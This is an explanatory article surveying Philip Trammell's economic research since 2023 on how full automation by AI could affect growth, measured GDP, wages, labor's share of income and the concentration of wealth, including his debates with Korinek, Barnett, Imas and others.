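# Philip Trammell's economics of advanced AI since 2023

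## Trammell's work since 2023 and how automation would change growth

Philip Trammell is an economist who studies how an economy would change if machines could do essentially all the work that people do now: how fast it would grow, what people would earn in it, and who would own it. He works mostly with growth theory, the branch of economics that studies output over decades rather than over the business cycle. Much of his writing since 2023 is about how little can be concluded from that theory.

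Trammell took his doctorate at Oxford, where he was an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, a centre for research on how to do the most good. The institute ran from 2018 to 2025, according to its *History of GPI*. The university's events listing, Oxford Talks, still listed him at Oxford in May 2024. He went to Stanford's Digital Economy Lab as a visiting graduate fellow, then became a postdoc there, working with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. Stanford's profile of him now lists him as a research scholar. By July 2026 he had also joined Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. His title is "Head of Economics" in the biography beneath his July 2026 report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, and "senior researcher" on Epoch AI's staff page, *Phil Trammell*.

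His best-known work is a literature review with Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Trammell dates the first version to about 2020, and the Global Priorities Institute (2021) publicized it in a forum post in February 2021. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the review as a working paper, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), in October 2023. The two rewrote it in September 2025, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026. On 7 February 2025 Trammell posted two short notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, one about wages and the other titled *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. On 29 December 2025 he and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published "Capital in the 22nd Century", an essay arguing that full automation would concentrate wealth. In 2026 he wrote a newsletter on redistribution with Epoch's Anson Ho (June),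 the report on research (July) and a long essay, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (August). He also wrote "Existential Risk and Growth" with Leopold Aschenbrenner.

### Complements, substitutes and two regularities

In all of this work, capital means everything productive besides human labor, including computers and robots as well as buildings and trucks. The labor share is the fraction of total income that goes to wages, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. How automation affects these shares depends on how easily capital can replace labor.

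Take a delivery firm with ten drivers and ten vans. If the firm buys ten more vans, most of them sit in the yard. The earnings of each van fall by more than the fleet grows, so the vans' part of the firm's income shrinks, and the number of drivers limits the number of deliveries. Economists call two such inputs gross complements. Now let the vans drive themselves. Each new van adds deliveries without a new driver, and as the fleet grows, so does its part of the income. Vans and drivers have become gross substitutes, and if one van always replaces the same number of drivers, they are perfect substitutes. The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 1. (The elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of vans to drivers rises when drivers become 1% more expensive relative to vans.)

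In the economy as a whole, capital and labor are still complements, or at most on the line between complements and substitutes. That helps explain two patterns that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957 and that have held up well in industrial countries since. Output per person grows at a roughly constant long-run rate, and labor's share of income stays roughly constant. Machines accumulate as output grows but people do not, so lasting growth has required technology that makes each worker more productive. Such technology has improved by about 2% a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. Capital then grows in step with the effective supply of labor.

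Two centuries of automation did not disturb these patterns. Trammell and Korinek explain this with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which output requires every task on a long list and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Each round of automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which has the same effect as making them more productive, so output keeps growing at a steady rate. The patterns break under full automation, when machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, without human labor. They also break if automation permanently outpaces the supply of capital, because people then still do some tasks that machines could do, and an extra machine takes over a worker's task.

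### When machines build machines

In the simplest version of such an economy, capital and labor are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor (which stays fixed), and A and B are the productivity of capital and labor. Since the machines can make anything, including more machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If owners reinvest a fraction s of output, the stock of machines grows at a rate of about sA, minus the share that wears out. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving uses the same equation in a 2026 technical note, where a value of 0.5 for A means that it takes two dollars' worth of machines to produce one dollar of output a year. If owners reinvest 30% of that output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows by 10% a year. Once machines produce most output, the economy grows at that rate too, and this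 capital-driven growth requires no new inventions or extra workers.

If A rises as well, growth accelerates. The robots double their numbers in the first year, triple them in the second, and so on. Inventors would have every reason to work on A, because once labor is no longer the bottleneck, better machines pay more than better tools for workers. BL meanwhile stays where it was or creeps up, so the labor share, BL/(AK + BL), falls toward zero. (Wages can still go either way, being a shrinking share of an exploding total.)

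Trammell and Korinek think people would not stop this process by saving less, at least on ordinary assumptions about households. The return on saving equals A. As A rises, the reward for postponing consumption compounds so quickly that consumption must explode too, unless people become ever less willing, at a fast enough rate, to trade present for future spending as they get richer. In one exceptional case, consumption grows rapidly while labor keeps its share of income. This happens if robots replace labor in building machines, but the elasticity of substitution in producing consumer goods is exactly 1, the dividing line between complements and substitutes. They set this case aside because it requires that exact value.

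The takeoff does not require a sudden advance in AI either. Suppose a robot that can do any job is possible but very expensive, and never improves. Ordinary growth raises wages every year, so the robot eventually becomes cheaper than a person. In the review's model, this happens once capital per worker exceeds (1/θ) × α/(1 − α), where θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital replaces when used as robots, and α is the share of income that goes to ordinary equipment. A robot ten times as expensive raises the threshold tenfold, but an economy that keeps growing still reaches it, though the date can't be inferred from this argument.

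The usual objection is that the planet is finite. To include natural resources, Trammell and Korinek write output as A × F(K, L)^a × W^(1 − a), where F combines capital and labor, W is a fixed stock of land and other resources, and a is the share of income that does not go to natural resources. After full automation F grows in step with K, and K grows in step with output. The growth rate of output, g_Y, must therefore equal g_A + a × g_Y, where g_A is the growth rate of technology, and rearranging gives

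g_Y = g_A/(1 − a)

Growth no longer accelerates forever, but it settles at a much higher rate than before automation. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. Before automation, only capital accumulates, with an exponent of about 1/3, and the same formula gives growth of 1.5% a year. After automation, everything except natural resources accumulates. If 5% of income goes to natural resources, the exponent is 0.95 and growth is 20% a year, enough to double output in less than four years.

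That figure is very sensitive to the resource share. The formula gives growth of 10% if the share is 10% of income, and 50% if it is 2%. The formula also assumes that the share stays constant, whereas a resource that is a true complement to everything else would take up a growing share of income and eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek reply that the share is below 5% today and not noticeably rising, and that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. They concede that the share has probably stayed low only because engineers kept finding ways to get more out of each unit of resources. If automated production outpaced those improvements, growth would eventually slow, but only after the resource share had risen a long way, so growth could accelerate for a long time first.

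### Automating research alone

Suppose instead that AI takes over research while people remain necessary for producing everything else. This is the scenario behind most talk of an intelligence explosion, and the review is far less certain about it. In the standard model the growth rate of technology is

g_A ∝ L^λ/A^β

where L now stands for the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much an additional researcher adds when many are already at work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Growth can hold steady only if the two forces cancel, which happens when g_A equals λ/β times the growth rate of the population. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about 1/3, meaning that research effort has to grow three times as fast as the technology it produces.

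If machines do the research, research effort grows with the capital stock, which grows with technology as well as population. The long-run growth rate of technology becomes λ/(β − λ) times population growth. If λ/β is 1/3, the rate rises from one third to one half of population growth, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year when population grows by 1% a year. With a constant population, technology would not sustain exponential growth.

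Automating research would produce a burst of research before the rest of the economy is automated. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human researchers. The capacity of those chips had been doubling about every ten months. Even a temporary burst of that size might last long enough to produce machines that automate everything else, after which capital would drive growth.

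The long-run result also depends heavily on the ratio λ/β. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that as research expanded it drew in less able people, and that without this effect λ/β would be about 3/5. Copies of one excellent AI model would not have this problem. With a ratio of 3/5, the formula implies that automation raises technology growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth. At a ratio of 1 or more the formula breaks down, because technology can then keep growing without population growth, and above 1 its growth is explosive. The ratio already appears to be above 1 in some industries. The efficiency of semiconductors has grown about five times as fast as the workforce improving them. In software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson find that the computation needed for a given AI capability has tended to halve each year, somewhat faster than the number of AI researchers has grown, which puts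 the ratio above 1 there as well.

These estimates assume that semiconductors and software improved through their own researchers' efforts, rather than by borrowing from other fields or learning from a growing stock of real-world data. A deeper problem is that some experiments may have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Progress would then have a maximum speed however many researchers were available, and automation would only bring the economy up to that maximum sooner. This is hard to rule out from past growth, because Bloom and colleagues measured only the ratio of λ to β. Commercial incentives could also slow progress, because innovators need some time ahead of competitors to recover their costs. In an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell pointed to the market for language models, where developers spend heavily on a lead that a competitor soon takes away.

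Trammell's July 2026 report addresses the first of these limits. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. In standard models, enough engineers could. Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", his term for whatever lets people or machines divide research into useful parts, carry them out at the same time and combine the results. Examples include a good simulator of the factory floor and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The effective amount of research is then the smaller of the available research effort and the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb.

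The outcome of AI improving itself depends on how fast this technology advances. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard prediction holds. If it advances more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it advances just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once rather than indefinitely. In Trammell's model, a software ratio above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed computing power.

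Nobody has measured how much AI researchers would duplicate each other's work as their number grows. They should be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with identical knowledge and can share code and logs instantly, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and recording when additional agents begin to duplicate work. Until someone runs experiments like that, forecasts that use past software progress to date an intelligence explosion rest on a usually unstated assumption about parallel work. The limit on parallel work applies to research, and does not stop machines of a given design from building more machines.

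### New goods and measured GDP

The discussion so far has treated output as a single quantity, but actual economies produce many goods. Growth in real GDP is an average of the growth rates of these goods, each weighted by its current share of spending. In his February 2025 post on GDP, Trammell showed that growth measured this way can slow during a technological explosion.

His example has a constant population and two goods. Each extra unit of the first is worth less to people the more they have, while each unit of the second gives the same satisfaction however much they consume. At the start only the first good exists, and both its quantity and GDP grow by 2% a year. Full automation then makes the second good possible. For 14 years productivity in both goods rises by 30% a year, and people put all the additional capacity into the second, until they consume 66 units of it for every unit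 of the first. After that, productivity grows by 100% a year in the first good and stays constant in the second. The first good's share of spending remains 1/67, because each doubling of its quantity halves the value of an extra unit. GDP therefore grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5%, a year, which is slower than before automation. If nobody had invented the second good, measured growth would be 100% a year, but everyone would be worse off.

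This resembles Baumol's cost disease, in which slow-growing services such as live music hold back measured growth. But here production of every good from the old economy grows much faster, and the drag comes from something that did not exist before. Better price surveys would not remove this drag. Trammell shows in the August 2026 essay that real GDP is sure to track living standards only if everyone has the same tastes and the rich and poor spend the same share of their budgets on each good, which they plainly do not.

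The example assumes that new goods grow more slowly than old ones, but semiconductors are a clear counterexample. The essay gives two reasons for the assumption. A wider range of goods spreads researchers more thinly, and producers who learn by doing learn slowly while a product is still rare and expensive. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows that the effect would be large enough to offset explosive growth in everything else. Trammell wrote in 2025 that he did not consider the argument a very strong reason to expect slow growth. He thought it much more likely than not that advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10% a year, the pace of the fastest catch-up growth in East Asia.

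By August 2026 he had put numbers on this. He gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen tenfold. If that doesn't happen, his central guess is that growth peaks six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate. He starts from the octopus, which can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year and so shows that very fast self-replication is physically possible. Even in this case, he gives a one-in-four chance that the peak is less than ten times today's rate. Overall, that makes about an even chance that measured growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. Trammell says he is better at producing such arguments than at weighing them.

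### Signs of a transition

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus examined whether data showed the economy approaching an "economic singularity", a point after which improvements in information technology make growth rise rapidly, and concluded that it was not near. If capital were starting to replace labor in general, growth should be speeding up, the capital share should be rising, and information technology should be making up a growing part of the capital stock. In their 2025 rewrite Trammell and Korinek report that none of these trends is strong enough to suggest a takeoff. Capital and labor are still complements, and the modest increases in the capital share probably have other causes. One of the two has since extended Nordhaus's tests to 2025 with the same result, and found little sign in the supply chains for robots and computers that machines are beginning to build machines without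 people.

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI Economic Indicators that includes a "Takeoff Tracker" modelled on Nordhaus's work. The lab's introduction to it, *Tracking the economic singularity*, explains why the tracker relies on direct measures of economic impact over more speculative early signals. The tracker covers productivity, infrastructure and the capital stock, as Pulse 2.0 reported in *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform*.

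Direct measures are much better suited to a transition that begins in production than to one that begins in research, because robots have to show up in the capital stock before they can transform anything. Trammell and Korinek point out that the theory predicts almost no warning in ordinary economic data if the transition begins in research, so the lack of warning signs up to 2025 is weak evidence against that path.

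The figures also have gaps where a takeoff might appear. In August 2026, Trammell and three colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that official statistics understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. They miss this income because the company designs its chips but outsources the manufacturing. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. For comparison, in the most modest of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a point to annual growth by 2030.

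## Wages and labor's share of income under full automation

Full automation could raise wages while labor's share of income falls toward zero. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labor share, and automation raises the first and lowers the second. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a forum post of 7 February 2025, Trammell works through the cases and concludes that theory alone can't determine whether wages rise or fall. He adds that people with strong opinions on the question often rely on an assumption they haven't noticed.

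### Three simple economies

The post takes the wage to be the marginal product of labor, meaning the extra output from one more worker. Employers would pay this much in a fully competitive market. A simple example is

Y = (√K + √L)²

Suppose L is 1. When K is also 1, output is 4 and the wage is 2, so workers get 50% of income. When K is 100, output is 121 and the wage is 11, but workers get only 9% of income. This economy could produce output without labor, since output equals K if nobody works. But capital still makes workers a little more productive, so a hundredfold increase in capital multiplies the wage by more than five.

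If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, an extra robot has no effect on the wage. For the wage to fall in an economy this simple, returns to scale must be decreasing, meaning that doubling both capital and labor less than doubles output. This could happen, for example, if robots and people have to share the same land, so that adding robots leaves less land for each worker.

| Economy (L = 1) | Wage at K = 1 | Wage at K = 100 | Labor share at K = 1 | Labor share at K = 100 |
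|---|---|---|---|---|
| (√K + √L)² | 2 | 11 | 50% | 9% |
| K + L | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| √(K + L) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 25% | 0.5% |

Wages need not collapse just because a robot can do a worker's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If cheap robots enter only bricklaying, the price of bricklaying falls, and bricklayers' wages fall with it. But if robots enter every trade at once and returns to scale are constant, a kilowatt-hour can produce as much as the worker did, so the owner of the power plant can charge a lot for it. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the immigrants have the same mix of skills as the natives, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain from trading with them, although natives with the most similar skills may lose.

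Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation near today's conditions, because natural resources receive so little of total income. If they receive a constant 5% and technology improves only capital, the formula in the review implies that wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 20 (it is 2 in the first example). If robots matched people equally well at every job, the elasticity would exceed any such limit.

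### How wages can fall with constant returns

The examples so far treat all capital as alike. But a warehouse company can buy forklifts for its staff, or it can build warehouses where robots do everything. Trammell represents this choice as

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α × (BL)^(1 − α)

Here z is the fraction of capital that workers use as equipment, A is the productivity of robot-only production, B is technology that makes workers more productive, and α is equipment's share of income in the part of the economy that employs people. Doubling both K and L still doubles output.

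Owners move capital between robots and workers' equipment until it earns the same return in both. If α is 1/3, the wage is then proportional to B/√A. Suppose robots' productivity, A, quadruples while B stays the same. Owners cut workers' equipment to an eighth of its former level, and the wage halves, even though the economy as a whole is richer. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress "labor-depleting". For wages to rise, B has to grow more than half as fast as A. In Trammell's experience, economists tend to overlook labor-depleting progress, while people without economics training tend to overlook the need for decreasing returns in the simpler story.

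Wages can also diverge. If people can't move between two kinds of work, and capital helps the first kind but perfectly replaces the second, wages rise in the first and stagnate or fall in the second, which could include most people.

### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Two weeks before Trammell's post, Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gave about a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace people in all work. The forecast covers only wages, and people might still live on dividends, welfare or charity.

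Barnett thinks that in the short run, AI workers could multiply as fast as factories can produce chips, while railways and other physical capital grow slowly. Each worker would then have less capital to work with. He concedes that this version is imprecise, because AI would also speed up construction and invention.

Trammell argues that physical limits will eventually stop technological progress. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, growing numbers of workers, human or artificial, have to share a fixed amount of land and energy. Before the Industrial Revolution, the same pressure drove wages down to subsistence, but they didn't stay below it because hungry populations shrank. AI workers don't eat, so wages can fall to the cost of running a machine. AI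 workers could also make food more expensive by competing for farmland. Comparative advantage means that people can still gain by trading with the machines, but their work may not pay enough to buy food.

In the comments on Trammell's post, Barnett wrote that they had reached almost exactly the same conditions for falling wages, though he considers those conditions more likely. Trammell replied that he might be the more pessimistic one, because capital could also move away from uses that help workers. Barnett's long-run argument is strong if one grants that progress ends and that some essential resource is fixed, but it gives no date for the fall in wages. Barnett says technology is still far from its limits, so the forecast for this century holds only if AI reaches those limits very quickly or the short-run shortage of physical capital is severe.

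### Why the level of wages is hard to calculate

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages as machines take over tasks in order of how much computation each task requires, from least to most. Wages rise at first, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks while machines make everything else plentiful. Wages fall when too few tasks remain for the available workers. In a simulation where machines can do every task within 20 years, output ends up growing by 18% a year, while the wage drops to the return on one unit of capital and stays there. With their parameters, that is a little over a third of the starting wage.

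If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages in their model collapse and then recover from about the ninth year, once capital is abundant again.

Trammell objects that the final wage is arbitrary. The problem is easiest to see in a simplified version of their economy, with the elasticity of 0.5 that they assume:

Y = 1/(1/K + 1/L)

The term 1/L is identical to 3 × 1/(3L), so no data on today's economy could distinguish an equation containing one from an equation containing the other. But if capital and labor become perfect substitutes, the first equation becomes Y = K + L, with a wage of 1, and the second becomes Y = K + 3 × 3L, with a wage of 9. Replacing 3 with other numbers could give any positive wage. Korinek and Suh in effect assume that a worker can do exactly as much as one unit of capital in every automated task, but today's data don't show how much capital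 it would take to replace a worker in tasks that no machine can do yet.

Trammell reports that Korinek agreed in discussion that the procedure had no particular justification, and their joint review repeats the objection. The objection undermines the predicted level of wages but not the general shape of their path. In the review, they still regard the initial rise as robust and an eventual fall as a real possibility. Estimating the level would require knowing how much capital it takes to build a robot that can replace a person, compared with the equipment that person uses. If the robot takes much more capital, most new capital goes into equipment and wages rise.

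### Why labor's share might stay high

Korinek and Suh also find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. This finding points to a gap in the definition of full automation. Some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that people value them partly because a human provides them. For example, some concertgoers would prefer a human performer even if a robot could play every note perfectly.

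Trammell gives the best statement of this objection to his own view in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K now stands for machine-made goods and L for human services. The formula seems to favor machines. They can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction without any human help, while human services can never add more than 1. But people eventually have enough of what the machines make. As K rises from 1 to 10, the value of one more machine-made good falls about 8,000-fold, while the value of one more human service stays the same. Prices follow these values. With L fixed at 1, labor's share of spending therefore rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Everyone who works is then a musician, an athlete or something similar, and people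 spend nearly all their income on them.

Standard models leave out this possibility because they combine all goods into a single "output" that can serve as either consumption or new capital. They also usually assume that people spend the same fraction of their income on each good no matter how rich they become. Trammell thinks both assumptions are wrong, but he expects human-intrinsic goods to slow the fall of the labor share, not prevent it.

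One reason is that other things besides human services will stay scarce, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts, flight paths for private jets and newly invented goods that nobody can mass-produce yet. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. Weapons, lawyers and other things people use to compete stay valuable because each side may want more than the other has. And some people may always want more capital, such as a utilitarian who wants to use it to create as many happy minds as possible.

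Human services also take up the customer's time. As machine-made entertainment improves, an hour at a human performance means giving up an hour of something better. Past a certain point, people would decline even a free performance, just as few would go back to riding slow, bumpy horses even for free. Appetite, stamina and space at home impose similar limits.

The most important reply is that machines will invent new goods. Coca-Cola Original had over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 and has under 20% today. As Americans bought more soda, competitors developed new drinks instead of making endless amounts of 7Up. Coca-Cola lost share even though it could limit its supply to keep the price up, and workers are less able to do that because no union covers the whole economy. Trammell also imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would eventually have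 enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, the share of income spent on singers is still close to zero, because people invented cars and smartphones.

Trammell accounts for new goods by changing the first part of the formula to N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N rises as people or machines invent new things. If N grows in step with K, the labor share falls from 50% when both are 1 to 9% at 10 and 1% at 100. The labor share therefore depends on whether invention keeps up with production.

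These are analogies, and Trammell admits that people may be an exception. Spectators pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, even though computers play better. But a high labor share might not help most workers if a few star performers earned nearly all of it.

### Imas and the relational sector

Alex Imas, a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, argues in his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* that performers are only a small part of the "relational sector". This sector includes every good or service whose value depends partly on the person who provides it, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. By his count, these fields already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He accepts that the labor share may shrink, but expects it to remain substantial.

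Imas's main evidence is that people change what they buy as they get richer. The richest fifth of US households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri attribute over 75% of the historical shift among agriculture, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and the rest to changing prices. If automation makes ordinary goods cheap, he expects people to spend the money they save on services provided by other people.

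In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell replied that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of income they spend on performers is still about zero. Comparing rich and poor people today shows what people buy when they have more money but the same goods to choose from, and automation will also change the goods. Both economists cite Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend relatively more on labor-intensive goods, but that new technology has still reduced the labor share.

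Imas and Trammell returned to the argument on Patel's podcast in June 2026. Imas called the ballerina "the wrong reference class" and suggested the doctor instead. Machines might take over the paperwork and phone calls, while patients continue to pay for a person who explains the diagnosis and comforts them. This answers the Mongolian example well, since singers are a poor guide to medicine. But people also pay doctors and teachers because no machine can yet do the whole job, and current spending doesn't show how much of the price is for the human presence. Imas agreed that the labor share would go to zero if the variety of machine-made goods grew fast enough and the variety of human services did not. Trammell said it could go either way.

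### What experiments show so far

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the preference for human work by asking people to bid for art prints. A human-made print was worth 44% more to bidders when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. A print made with AI was worth only 21% more, which Imas attributes to a sense that AI could always produce another. On the podcast, however, he said that the number of copies didn't affect the AI print's value. Either version suggests that buyers see AI art as less exclusive. But the percentages measure the value of owning the only copy, so they don't show how much more people would pay for a human nurse.

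In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the preference more directly, in a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Some games were designed by people directing an AI coding agent, others by AI alone. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the games people had designed. Disclosing whether a person or AI had designed a game made no detectable difference. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the others when buyers weren't told who the designer was and 6.0 cents more when they were. Buyers who weren't told could not distinguish the two kinds of game.

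This is stronger evidence than a survey because buyers spent real money. But they played each game for about a minute and never met its designer, which is very different from seeing a therapist every week. Music also seems to differ from games. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found that listeners enjoy and even prefer AI-generated songs, but that their preferences shift when they learn that AI made them.

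### What would settle the disagreement

Imas wants researchers to measure the preference for human involvement one task at a time. They would offer people a service done entirely by machines, then the same service with a person doing one part, and record how much more people pay for the second version. Nobody has this data for most of the 50 million jobs he counts. Researchers would also have to repeat the measurements as machine-made alternatives improve, which Trammell expects them to do. If people still paid more for human involvement when the machines were much better, that would support Imas's view.

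Economists also need to know how quickly people tire of what machines make, and computing is an early test. Patel cited a finding by Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen despite enormous growth in the number of transistors. So far, then, the value of each unit of computing power has fallen faster than the quantity has risen, as in the formula that drives the labor share to 99%. But Patel added that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, cost more to rent in June 2026 than three years earlier, because better models had made it more useful. If the share of income spent on computing rises steadily while chips become abundant, that would support Trammell's view.

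To detect whether full automation has begun anywhere, Trammell suggests tracing each product back through its supply chain and adding up the income that goes to capital at every stage. For computers and electronics made in the United States, capital's share has stayed at about 50%, because people still do much of the work behind the machines. Once the share approaches 100% for some product, economists could observe whether buyers soon have enough of it or keep finding new uses. But Trammell's prediction depends mostly on goods that nobody has invented yet, which economists can't test in advance.

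## The argument that wealth will concentrate

If nearly all income comes from machines, a person's income depends mostly on how much capital they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that unless governments redistribute heavily, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs.

The argument starts from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty. He argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, until a shock such as a major war destroys the large fortunes, because the rich save more of their income than the poor do and earn higher returns on their savings. His examples include American university endowments, which earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010. The largest endowments earned the highest returns because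 they could hire better managers and choose from more investments.

### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

Trammell and Patel accept Piketty's claims about saving and returns, but not that these have been enough to make incomes ever more unequal. Concentrated ownership of an asset has little effect on income inequality unless the asset earns a large share of total income. For example, two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, and this hardly affects inequality. Capital has historically earned 20–40% of income in rich countries, so the future of inequality largely depends on whether that share rises or falls as the rich accumulate more capital.

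As long as capital and labor are gross complements, like vans and drivers, capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates. An owner who accumulates more capital earns more, but if every owner does so, the return on capital falls so far that owners together earn less, while wages rise. Inequality could still grow for other reasons, but inequality caused by accumulation tended to correct itself.

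Piketty assumed the opposite, that capital and labor have been gross substitutes for centuries. Most of the evidence is against him. A 2019 review by Michael Knoblach and colleagues covered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labor. If Piketty were right, they would have concentrated on improving capital instead. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that can do the same work, for example, making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. If he were right, growth would also have accelerated as technology improved, instead of staying roughly steady.

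According to Trammell and Patel, Piketty's only evidence for his assumption was that when capital was unusually scarce in Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, its share of income dipped instead of rising. Strict regulation of capital in those years could explain the dip. Matthew Rognlie also argued in 2014 that if one leaves out housing and corrects for depreciation and changing prices, capital's quantity and its share of income moved in opposite directions, as they should if capital and labor are complements.

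Full automation removes the correction. A robot that needs no operator stays useful even when there are billions of others, so capital's share of income can rise toward 100%. The essay originally said that the correction "will break", but now says it "is likely to break". It discusses Piketty's mistake at length because the more wrong he was about the past, the more would change once his assumption came true.

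Ben Thompson doubts that people would run out of valuable work. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only 1% did two centuries later. He says the rest moved into better-paid work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, such as podcasting. He also expects people to keep wanting things from other people, which repeats the objection about human-intrinsic goods. The history of farming is weak evidence because former farm workers moved into factories and offices where machines still needed people. The essay he disputes also argues only that labor's share of income will become small, and a note added to it in January 2026 says that people may still work, even for very high wages.

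### Who owns capital now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (The essay first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report that has since gone offline and that Trammell suspects was wrong.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

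But people don't all own the same mix of assets. About half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually all or part of their own home, and a cheap house is unlikely to gain much from automation because it can't help to make computers, robots or energy. Quadrillionaires might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they would have no use for an ordinary house in Kansas City. Land might become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world, but someone buying a house is mostly paying for a building that slowly wears out or for being near other people, neither of which robots need. The median US house costs $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

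Companies are much better placed to gain from automation, and few people own much of them. The wealthiest 1% of US households own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. Even if ownership were equal within each of these groups, the Gini coefficient for stock ownership would be 0.9, and inequality within the groups pushes it higher. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. Ownership of AI startups is even more concentrated. Homeowners could sell their homes and buy shares before automation arrives, but buyers who expected the same future would not pay much for the homes.

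### How fortunes would pull apart

If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient for income of perhaps 0.95. An earlier essay on the blog No Set Gauge reached roughly this conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes that essay as arguing that everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and each person's share of the total would stay the same. Trammell and Patel expect more extreme inequality because they expect people to save different fractions of their income and earn different returns.

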